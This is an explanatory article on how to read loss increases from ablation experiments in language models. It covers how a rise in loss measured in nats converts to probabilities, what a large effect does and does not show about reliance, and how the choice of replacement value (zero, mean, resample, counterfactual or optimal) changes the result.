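# What ablation effect sizes measured in loss tell us about model reliance

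## What is an ablation, and what could "reliance" mean?

An ablation is an experiment in which a researcher disables one part of a trained neural network, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much worse the network performs. For language models, a common measure is prediction loss, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. A large rise naturally suggests that the model relies heavily on the disabled part. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, draw this conclusion when they search for the parts that carry out a task, and engineers draw it when they choose parts to remove to make a model cheaper to run. Whether the conclusion holds depends on what "relies" means, and people use the word for several different claims.

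### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. The cross-entropy loss at one position is

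loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

A model's loss at a position is zero if it gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if it gave it one half, and 1.39 nats if it gave it one quarter. The nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The loss on a dataset is the average over all positions, so a small rise everywhere and a large rise at a few positions can raise the average by the same amount.

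### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token. Layer by layer, components take the stream as input, compute something from it and add the result back. Attention heads carry information between positions: a head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and brings over a weighted mixture of what the streams there contain. MLP blocks (also known as feed-forward networks) process each position separately, and each block consists of many simple units, its neurons. Leaving normalization aside, one layer turns the stream *h* into *h′* in two steps:

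u = h + (sum of the attention heads' outputs, computed from h)

h′ = u + MLP(u)

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so that output stays available to every later layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared channel that links even non-adjacent layers, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares it to a radio band with room for millions of nearly separate channels. Disabling one component therefore removes its output from the sum and also changes the input to everything downstream.

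Normalization complicates the sum because the model rescales the stream before each attention layer, each MLP block, and the unembedding. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many experiments, does this with layer norm, which subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Removing one large term changes the divisor, which changes the weight of every other term.

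Many large models replace some MLP blocks with mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer contains many smaller MLPs, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In the version that Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, set out, the router gives each expert a score for the current token, runs only the K experts with the highest scores, and multiplies each one's output by its score:

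h′ = u + (sum of the shared experts' outputs) + (score-weighted sum of the K routed experts' outputs)

Shared experts process every token, regardless of routing. Dai and colleagues added them to hold common knowledge that each routed expert would otherwise have to learn separately. OLMoE, one of three open models tested in *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026), has no shared experts and runs eight of its 64 experts per layer for each token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs six of 64 routed experts plus two shared ones. Disabling a shared expert affects every token, while disabling a routed expert affects only the tokens sent to it and later positions that attend to them. A rarely chosen expert will therefore tend to have a small average effect, however useful it is for the tokens it processes.

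### Ablation and the loss increase

A component, from here on, is any part of a network that a researcher can ablate: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block, an expert, a whole layer or a direction in the space of activations. To ablate it is to replace its activity with a value that does not carry its normal information, while all the weights stay unchanged. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over some dataset or its value on another input, and the choice affects the result. The loss increase is

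Δ = loss(ablated model) − loss(intact model)

with both losses measured on the same data. A positive Δ means that the ablation did damage.

Studies measure the effect of an ablation in different ways, so their effect sizes are not on one scale. Engmann and colleagues compute the loss on the actual next token. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure how far the ablated model's predictions depart from the intact model's. Others measure the drop in correct answers.

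Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" in another sense. As *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) points out, such studies usually justify a design choice by showing that a new module improves performance, and researchers typically make the change before training. The network can then learn to manage without the module as it trains, which isn't possible when a component is removed after training.

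Indirect object identification (IOI) is a task that recurs throughout this literature. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* to work out how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, picks the name that is not repeated. They traced most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. An ablation can therefore raise the loss without lowering accuracy. If it halved Mary's probability but left it above John's, the loss would rise by 0.69 nats and the model would still rank Mary above John.

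### From brain lesions to language models

The method is about two centuries old. In the early 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away successive layers of the cerebellum, mostly in birds, and saw the animals stagger as if drunk. He concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, had assigned the reproductive instinct to the same organ. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* (Eling and Finger, 2019) recounts his reply to Flourens. Gall asked how anyone could know that the damage stopped at the part removed, and argued that the loss of a function does not show that the missing part was solely responsible for it. He was wrong about the cerebellum, but his objection was good and applies almost word for word to neural networks.

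Neurologists faced the same difficulty with human patients. In the 1860s Paul Broca linked the loss of speech in a patient known as "Tan" to damage in the left frontal lobe. According to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, Pierre Marie objected at the start of the twentieth century that Tan's brain damage was extensive and poorly studied.

Lesioning came to artificial networks through pruning, the removal of parts to make a network smaller. At the end of the 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, which is the same quantity as Δ. They preferred this measure to the size of a unit's connections because large connections may cancel each other out or feed into units that are already saturated, and that reason still holds. In one test, a network had four inputs but needed only the first, which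 predicted the answer perfectly. Training still built sizeable connections to two of the others, in line with their partial correlation with the answer. The relevance measure was high for the first input and close to zero for the rest.

In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied the same idea to single weights and called the change in the training objective after a deletion the weight's "saliency". With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights in a digit-recognition network and lose almost no performance. An engineer needs only a ranking of what to cut and can repair the network afterwards, but interpretability researchers treat Δ as evidence about how the intact network works. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviewed methods that neuroscience and deep learning could share, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023)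 explicitly describes ablation as the counterpart of a lesion study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers who had looked for meaningful parts in vision networks later extended the search to language models, and the IOI study belongs to that later work.

### Five readings of a large Δ

A researcher who reports a large Δ might mean, or a reader might hear, any of these claims:

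1. **Use.** The intact model uses information that the component computes.
2. **Irreplaceability.** Nothing else in the model can supply what the component supplied.
3. **Specialization.** The component serves particular inputs or tasks.
4. **Fragility.** The model as a whole breaks easily when it loses small parts.
5. **Replacement harm.** The value that the researcher put in place of the component's activity did damage of its own.

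Use, or how far the intact model's performance depends on what the component computes, comes closest to what most people mean by reliance, though formal definitions of it disagree. A component can be in use and still have a small Δ, because other components may compensate when it is removed. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only after the heads that normally do so are ablated. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts in OLMoE, the average loss rose by less than 0.083 nats in the early and middle layers they tested, but by 0.431 in the last layer. A large Δ is therefore some evidence that the component had no full substitute, but we can't tell from a small Δ whether the model was using the component. Even irreplaceability holds only for the frozen network, as the success of retraining in Le Cun and colleagues'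 experiments shows.

Inferences about specialization can be checked on a system whose workings are known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games they tried, removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect, and some transistors were necessary for only one game. Those transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which one game happened to need in a way the others did not, though a lesion researcher might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Li and Subramani found a similar result in language models. Disabling the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for one task damaged that task about as much as disabling the set that mattered most for a different task.

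A specialized component can also have a small Δ. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units on a rule with one exception. One unit handled fifteen cases and the other handled the exception. They estimated the first unit's relevance at 1.49 and the second's at 0.17. The second unit scored lower only because its case was rare.

The effect of an ablation depends partly on how fragile the whole system is. Many single transistors can stop every game when removed, largely because the chip was built without spare parts. Neural networks also differ in fragility. In experiments that Barrett and colleagues review, image classifiers that had memorized their training data lost accuracy faster under ablation than classifiers that had learned something general. A Δ that is unremarkable in a brittle network may therefore be alarming in a robust one.

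The last reading concerns the experiment more than the model. Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of the component's information, and spoofing is the damage from false or contradictory information that the new value passes to later components. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. The measured effect can also depend on which replacement is used. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the same small set of language-related neurons in a 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points with average values, 8.5 with zeros, and 19.6 with values from inputs chosen to point towards a wrong answer.

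To compare these readings, suppose a researcher sets the output of one attention head to zero and the average loss on a test set rises from 3.00 to 3.20 nats, so Δ = 0.20. Each row below describes a different model in which this could happen.

| What goes on inside the model | How the 0.20 nats come about | Readings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The head helps at every position, and nothing makes up for its loss | 0.20 at each position | Use, irreplaceability |
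| The head contributes more than that, but other heads make good part of the loss | 0.50 lost, 0.30 recovered | Use |
| The head helps only with names, which are one token in twenty, and nothing makes up for its loss | 4.0 at 5% of positions, nothing elsewhere | Use, irreplaceability, specialization |
| The head's information is of no use, but any disturbance of this size in its layer upsets the model | 0.20 for this head, and 0.20 for random noise of the same size | Fragility |
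| The head's output is the same on every input, and later components need that constant | 0.20 with zero, nothing with the head's average value | Replacement harm |

A researcher who has only the average loss cannot tell which of these models they are studying. Splitting the loss by token would identify the head that handles names, and repeating the ablation with the average value instead of zero would identify the head with constant output. The first two rows are harder to tell apart because Δ doesn't include the 0.30 nats that other heads recover.

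## How large is a loss increase of one nat, or a hundredth of one?

A loss increase is a difference between two logarithms, so it converts into a ratio of probabilities. When the average loss rises by Δ, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is multiplied by e^−Δ. Many papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss and so grows by a factor of e^Δ. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that "log-perplexity" is another name for the cross-entropy loss.

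| Δ (nats) | Probability of the correct token | Perplexity | A token that had 50% now has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | × 0.990 | × 1.010 | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | × 0.905 | × 1.105 | 45.2% |
| 0.69 | × 0.50 | × 2.0 | 25% |
| 1 | × 0.37 | × 2.72 | 18.4% |

Up to about 0.1 nats, Δ is close to the fraction by which the correct token's probability falls, so an increase of 0.01 nats lowers that probability by about 1%. This is negligible for a single token, but losses add up over a text. With a Δ of 0.01 per token, the total loss on a 1,000-token passage rises by 10 nats, and the model becomes about 22,000 times less likely to produce that exact passage.

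A loss increase can also be compared with the progress between generations of models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of the company's base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the figures overfeed.news relayed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). From the same record, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a decline of about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and 0.156 a year since then. On that code, a hundredth of a nat equals five or six months of progress at the old rate and about three weeks at the new one.

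An ablation that raised GPT-4's loss by 0.08 nats on this test set would give it the same loss as GPT-3.5 but would not make the two models equivalent, because models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses in OpenAI's record, although almost three years separate them, and attributes most of the progress between them to training after the base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

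### What the average hides

An ablation that costs 0.02 nats at every token and one that costs 2 nats at one token in a hundred have the same Δ. In the first case a token that had a probability of 50% now has 49%, and no user would notice. In the second, 99 tokens are untouched and the hundredth drops from 50% to 7%. If those tokens are closing brackets, the model can no longer write working code. When some tokens are unaffected and the rest are harmed,

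Δ = (share of tokens affected) × (mean loss increase on those tokens)

The share depends on the test data as much as on the model. If the corpus had twice as many closing brackets, the second ablation would have a Δ of 0.04, even though the component and its effect on each bracket would be the same.

An ablation's effect can vary widely across tokens. When Engmann and colleagues removed most of the active experts in OLMoE's last layer, loss rose by 0.431 nats on average, but the median rise was below 0.02 and the 95th percentile was 2.633. The 5% of tokens with the largest increases contributed at least 0.13 nats of that average. At least half of the tokens lost less than 2% of their probability, but a reader who took the mean as typical would think most had lost about a third. Reporting the median and a high percentile next to the mean takes one extra line and prevents this mistake.

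### Loss on the next token and distance from the intact model

An ablation can also raise the probability of the correct token, and these gains cancel harms in Δ. Suppose the intact model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.50 at each of two positions, and the ablated model assigns it 0.80 at one and 0.31 at the other. The loss falls by about 0.47 nats at the first position and rises by about the same amount at the second, so Δ is about zero even though both predictions have changed substantially.

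Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence registers such changes. It compares the intact model's probability *p* with the ablated model's probability *q* for every token *v* in the vocabulary:

KL = sum over v of p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so values at different positions can't cancel. If each position in the example has only one other possible token, the KL divergences are 0.22 and 0.08 nats, which average 0.15.

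The expected Δ equals the ablated model's KL divergence from the true distribution of next tokens minus the intact model's. If the intact model predicted that distribution perfectly, Δ would on average equal the ablated model's KL divergence from the intact model. Li and Janson warn that this assumption may be unreasonable. Larger models have losses more than a nat lower than GPT-2's, so GPT-2's predictions are a poor approximation of the true distribution.

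Li and Janson nevertheless prefer KL for finding the components behind a task. A component may worsen a model's predictions on one kind of text while improving them on others, and removing it would then lower the loss on the first kind. A search for the components that give the lowest loss on that text would discard it, although it helps produce the model's actual predictions. KL has the opposite weakness, which they illustrate with a model that computes near-optimal predictions and then adds noise that makes them neither better nor worse on average. Removing the noise gives a Δ of zero and a positive KL. Loss on real text is the more direct measure of how much a model's performance depends on a component, and KL is a useful check on whether a small Δ results from large changes that cancel out.

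Studies of narrow tasks often use simpler measures. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of one chosen wrong answer, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Accuracy records whether the right answer has the highest score, and rank is its position when all answers are ordered by score. To see how these measures differ, suppose that after "John gave a drink to" a model gives "Mary" 50%, "her" 40% and "John" 10%, and that "Mary" is correct. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 1.61.

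| Change to the logits | Δ (nats) | KL (nats) | Logit difference, Mary − John | Rank of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logits halved | +0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1 |
| All logits doubled | −0.17 | 0.08 | 3.22 | 1 |
| Score of "her" raised by 1 | +0.52 | 0.12 | 1.61 | 2 |

Raising the score of "her" increases the loss the most and makes the model's answer wrong, but it leaves the logit difference unchanged because neither name's score changes. Halving every logit changes the loss and the logit difference but not the order of the answers. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, report rank because rescaling the logits cannot change it, so it separates evidence for an answer from confidence in it.

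### When only the confidence changes

Some neurons do little except rescale the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the vocabulary. These neurons have large output weights, but they write along directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Their output makes the residual stream larger, so the final layer norm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares the effect to temperature, the number a sampler divides the logits by to make a model's output more or less random.

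To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activity on 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the layer norm's divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two versions had about the same effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part, and sometimes most, of the effect.

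One of the six neurons slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents a spike in loss where the model is confidently wrong. Ablating it therefore lowers the loss slightly on many tokens and raises it sharply on a few, and these changes partly cancel in Δ. Stolfo and colleagues avoided the cancellation by averaging the absolute loss change across tokens. On passages that repeat themselves, capping this neuron's activation at its earlier average cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%.

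Ablating such a component can leave the average loss almost unchanged. In one experiment in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating three of these neurons in a GPT-2 model lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the vision model MambaVision, however, Kousar and Zia attribute loss increases of up to about 0.1 nats to changes in confidence alone. Such an increase makes the model worse for anyone who uses its probabilities, but makes no difference to someone who always takes its top answer.

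### Different baselines and different models

Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 raises the loss on that token by about half a nat, and so does lowering it from 0.010 to 0.006. The first change makes a nearly certain token only somewhat more likely than not, while the second leaves an unlikely token unlikely. Two ablations with equal Δ can therefore have different practical effects if one raises the loss on easy tokens and the other on hard ones.

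The same difficulty arises for whole models. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. An increase of 0.05 nats is modest for a model 0.5 nats above this floor and serious for one 0.2 nats above it. Nobody knows the floor for ordinary text. As Li and Janson note, a long sequence rarely occurs twice, so we can't observe how often different tokens follow it. Dividing Δ by the model's total loss doesn't help, because the total includes the unknown floor.

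Δ also depends on how a model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a paragraph into 100 tokens and another splits it into 80, and an ablation raises each model's total loss on the paragraph by 8 nats. The first has a Δ of 0.08 and the second a Δ of 0.10. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but not the effects of different training data and methods, which Don't Worry About the Vase also lists among the reasons why losses are hard to compare between model families.

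### Loss recovered and equivalent compute

Researchers working with sparse autoencoders have tried two ways to put loss increases on a more meaningful scale. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct the activity at one point in a model using a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary. To test one, researchers replace the original activity with the reconstruction and measure Δ, which here reflects the reconstruction's errors.

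The more common scale is "loss recovered". *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) defines it with three losses, measured with the original activity, with the reconstruction, and with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does as badly as zeros scores 0. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that setting the whole residual stream to zero causes such a high loss that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If zeros raise the loss by 8 nats, a reconstruction that raises it by 0.16 scores 98%, although 0.16 is twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's code. The score's denominator, which is the loss increase from ablation, also depends on the place in the model. *Gemma Scope* (2024) notes that replacing the residual stream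 with its average raises the loss far more than replacing a single layer's output, so equal scores at these two places can correspond to very different loss increases.

Instead of the fraction of loss recovered, Gao and colleagues proposed measuring how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the altered model. When they inserted their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss was that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

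The conversion relies on the regular way in which loss falls as training compute grows. A common fit has the excess over the floor shrinking as a power of compute. If *L* is the intact model's loss, *E* the floor and *a* the exponent, then

equivalent share of compute = ( (L − E) / (L + Δ − E) )^(1/a)

With *a* = 0.15 as an illustration, a Δ of 0.05 nats reduces a model that was 0.5 nats above the floor to the equivalent of 53% of its compute, and one that was 0.2 nats above it to 23%. Unlike raw Δ, this scale corrects for the baseline, but it depends on an estimate of the floor. It also uses the average loss, so an ablation that destroys one skill can get the same figure as a smaller compute budget that weakens every skill.

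Calibrating the conversion also requires a series of models trained in the same way with different budgets. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had such a series, but most researchers do not, which probably helps explain why zero-based scores remain in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both report such scores. These scores bunch near their ceiling. In a table in the second paper, the score rises only from 0.979 to 0.997 as the number of active latents increases from about 107 to 1,924. The remaining damage falls sevenfold over the same range, from 2.1% to 0.3% of the zero-ablation loss. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses that remaining share as its score, so a lower number is better there.

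*Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope* (2024) report the raw loss increase. This is also the safest choice for ablations, as long as the paper gives the intact model's loss too. Readers can then compute whichever ratio they want, but they couldn't recover the increase in nats from a ratio alone.

### Sampling error and heavy tails

Any measured Δ is an estimate from a finite sample of tokens. Since the intact and ablated models process the same text, the standard error of Δ should come from the difference in loss at each token. It is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of tokens. Easy and hard tokens differ in loss by several nats, but taking the difference removes most of that variation. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which neighboring tokens are not, so a careful analysis resamples whole documents instead of single tokens.

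The number of tokens needed to estimate Δ depends on how the loss increase is distributed across them. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.02 nats at every token, a sample of any size will show a Δ of 0.02. If it raises the loss by 2 nats at one token in a hundred, a random sample of 200 tokens has a 13% chance of containing no affected tokens, and a sample containing four gives double the true value. About 10,000 independent tokens would narrow the 95% interval in this case to roughly ±0.004. Test set sizes vary widely in this literature. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* used about 160,000 tokens for its evaluations during training, and *Llama Scope* used 50 million.

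Li and Janson explain that KL divergence needs fewer tokens than the ordinary loss because it uses the intact model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The ordinary loss uses only the token that came next.

A small sample is especially weak evidence that a component does nothing, because a confidence interval that includes zero may also include effects large enough to matter. Kousar and Zia therefore ran equivalence tests on differences in accuracy. They called an effect equivalent to zero only if its whole 90% interval lay within 0.10 percentage points of zero, a margin they chose before their main runs. They computed the intervals by resampling their 50,000 test images 2,000 times, keeping each image's results under the different conditions together. The same test works for loss if the researcher chooses a margin in nats beforehand.

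Heavy tails can also make standard tests give conflicting results. Engmann and colleagues compared the damage from removing each of two experts at 200 positions, using a t-test and a Wilcoxon test. The t-test concerns the mean difference, while the Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the differences and so gives a few huge values little weight. In one comparison the t-test gave p = 0.002, below their corrected threshold of 0.0025, and the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.036. They treated such conflicts as noise. This is a sensible guard against results that depend on a few positions, but it could also discard a component that matters only at rare positions. Only a larger sample of those positions could distinguish the two cases.

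## What difference does the replacement value make?

The choice of replacement value affects the loss increase partly because different replacements remove different things. They therefore answer different questions about the component.

### Five replacements

Let *a*(*x*), a number or a vector, be the component's activity on input *x*. Let *x′* be another input, drawn at random from a reference dataset.

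| Ablation | Value put in place of a(x) | Question it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How much worse is the model if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | μ, the average of a(x′) over the dataset | How much worse is it if the component gives its average output on every input? |
| Resample | a(x′) for one random x′ | How much worse is it if the component responds to an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited copy of x | How much worse is it if the component's output lacks one chosen fact about the input? |
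| Optimal | a\*, the constant that does the least average damage | How well can the rest of the model do with no information from the component? |

Zero ablation of a transformer component is equivalent to deleting it, because the component's output is one term in a sum. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a fixed bias. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses both facts to shrink models.

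Resample ablation comes from causal scrubbing, a method Chan and colleagues published in 2022 for testing explanations of a model. To test the explanation that a component ignores some feature of the input, researchers replace the component's activity with its activity on an input that differs in that feature. If the explanation is correct, the model's behavior should not change. Plain resample ablation tests the strongest such explanation, that nothing the component responds to matters, so the replacement activity can come from any other input.

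Counterfactual ablation inserts activity from a prompt that has been edited as little as possible. In the indirect object task, the edited prompt is the same sentence with different names. In Greater-Than, another common task, the model completes "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", and the edit changes 1889 to 1801 so that nearly every ending becomes valid. Li and Janson point out that this works only when the two prompts align token by token. Adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later token by one position, so the inserted activity belongs to the wrong words.

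### What a quadratic approximation predicts

If the replacement changes the activity only a little, some algebra relates the results of the different methods. Take the damage to be the KL divergence of the ablated model's predictions from the intact model's. It is zero when the activity is unchanged and can't be negative, so its slope at that point is zero. To second order, shifting the activity by δ does damage of

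½ δᵀFδ

where *F*, the curvature, measures how sensitive the predictions are to shifts in each direction. Suppose *F* is the same on every input, and the activity has mean μ and covariance Σ. Averaging over inputs gives:

- **Mean:** δ = μ − a(x), and the average damage is ½ tr(FΣ).
- **Resample:** δ = a(x′) − a(x). The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so the damage is tr(FΣ).
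- **Zero:** δ = −a(x), and the damage is ½ tr(FΣ) + ½ μᵀFμ.

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the activity is a single number with variance σ², tr(FΣ) equals Fσ².

If a component's activity has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, with *F* = 0.02, mean ablation raises the loss by ½ × 0.02 × 1 = 0.01 nats and resample ablation raises it by 0.02. Zero ablation raises it by 0.01 + ½ × 0.02 × 9 = 0.10 nats, ten times as much as mean ablation. The extra 0.09 nats come from removing the constant 3, which is the same on every input and so carries no information about any of them. If the mean activity were zero, zero and mean ablation would give the same result, and resampling would raise the loss most. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention.

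*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) examines register tokens, a component of vision models with a large constant part. Registers are extra positions that correspond to no part of the image and that the model uses for global computation. Setting them to zero in a small DINOv3 model cut its classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their average values, random noise of matching mean and variance, or registers from other images kept accuracy within 0.1 points of 62.0%. Giving the token that summarizes the whole image its average value cut accuracy to 0.1%, so mean ablation can do harm. The models need register-like values in those positions, but for these tasks the values don't have to come from the same image.

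In the quadratic model no constant does better than the mean, since any other constant *c* adds ½(c − μ)ᵀF(c − μ). Optimal and mean ablation are then the same thing. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives the best constant for a single unit when the curvature varies between inputs and the loss may have a slope:

best constant = (curvature-weighted average of the activity) − (average slope) / (average curvature)

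The first term can be far from the ordinary mean. Suppose the activity is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the other 10%, where the predictions are nine times as sensitive to it. The mean is 1, but the best constant is 5, which does 39% less damage than the mean. The second term vanishes for KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the intact activity. It may not vanish for the loss on the actual next token, because a constant shift may happen to improve the model's predictions on the chosen data.

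### Which dataset the mean comes from

A description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it names the dataset used to compute the mean. If the mean comes from other data and equals ν instead of μ, the quadratic model predicts additional damage of ½(ν − μ)ᵀF(ν − μ). Zero ablation is the case where ν is zero.

The size of the reference set also matters, because an average over *n* random inputs is noisy. The expected damage is ½(1 + 1/n) tr(FΣ). With *n* = 1 this is resample ablation, with *n* = 7 it is 14% above the value for a perfect mean, and with *n* = 100 it is 1% above. Measurements fit this pattern. When Parodi and colleagues varied their reference set from 100 to 5,000 images, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) used far fewer examples on the indirect object task and found that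 the ablated model kept more of its performance as the reference set grew.

Averages can also leak information. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position, but only the longest prompt reached the last position, so the mean there would have been that prompt's own activity. They pooled the later positions to avoid this.

The contents of the dataset matter most, because an average keeps whatever its inputs have in common. In all indirect object sentences, the next word should be a name. An average over those sentences preserves that information, so a head that supplies nothing else will have a Δ near zero. An average over ordinary web text would remove most of it, and the same head could then have a large Δ.

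In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the replacement value changed the apparent role of a single attention head. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity and picked a latent that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zero-ablating one head in layer 12 cut that latent's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head drives it. Mean-ablating the same head raised the activity by 7%. The researcher concluded that the apparent circuit had disappeared, but the average came from 2,000 test sequences that all contained a repetition. If the head signals that a repetition is under way, that signal would be present in every sequence and therefore in the average. The results show that the latent depends on the head's average output over those sequences and not on its variation between them. An average over ordinary text would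 help show whether that output is a signal of repetition or a constant that the head always adds.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output in the same way, into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. The study compares a base model's attention heads with those that emerge when the model learns to reason. In preliminary tests, mean-ablating either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the study used zero ablation, which it calls an "intentionally aggressive removal test". Zero ablation is a reasonable test of what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely. But if it shows a bigger difference between the groups than mean ablation does, that may only mean that their average outputs differ.

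### Deletion and spoofing

The quadratic model assumes that damage depends only on how far the replacement value is from the original. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of the component's information, from spoofing, in which the new value itself misleads the model. A spoofing value can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can contradict the information from other components and put the model in a state that did not occur in training.

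Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers, and one component's activity sets the difference between their logits. Normally the model gives the right answer 99% probability. Replacing the activity with a neutral value lowers this to 50%, a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, which is the effect of deletion. Replacing it with a value from an input with the other answer lowers the probability to 1%, a divergence of 4.5 nats. A random input has the other answer half the time, so resample ablation gives an average divergence of 2.25 nats, about three and a half times that of the neutral value. The quadratic approximation predicts only 0.10 nats for the neutral value and 0.21 for resampling. It fails because a small shift in the logits barely changes a confident model's output, but a large shift changes it a lot.

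Contradictory information is a particular problem when prompts differ in structure. The indirect object dataset contains many sentence templates, so resampling can insert activity from "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument" into a sentence about friends who found a bone. Almost every position then receives activity from a different word. Li and Janson found that resampling caused relatively high damage on the indirect object task and relatively low damage on Greater-Than, which has a single template.

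Many papers describe these problems as ablation pushing the model "out of distribution". Li and Janson consider this description too imprecise. The neurons in a layer are so closely related that changing almost any one of them creates a combination the model has never produced, even when the change doesn't affect later layers. A replacement value can also fit perfectly with the other neurons' values and still point the model toward the wrong answer.

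Their remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces a component's activity with the constant a\* that does the least average damage. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. Let *g*(*c*) be the average damage when the constant *c* replaces the component's activity on every input. If a random replacement doesn't depend on the input, its expected damage is an average of *g*(*c*) over the values it might take. That average can't be lower than the minimum of *g*, which is *g*(a\*). Zero, mean and resample ablation therefore all do at least as much damage as optimal ablation. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the edited prompt still depends on the original and can carry useful information about it.

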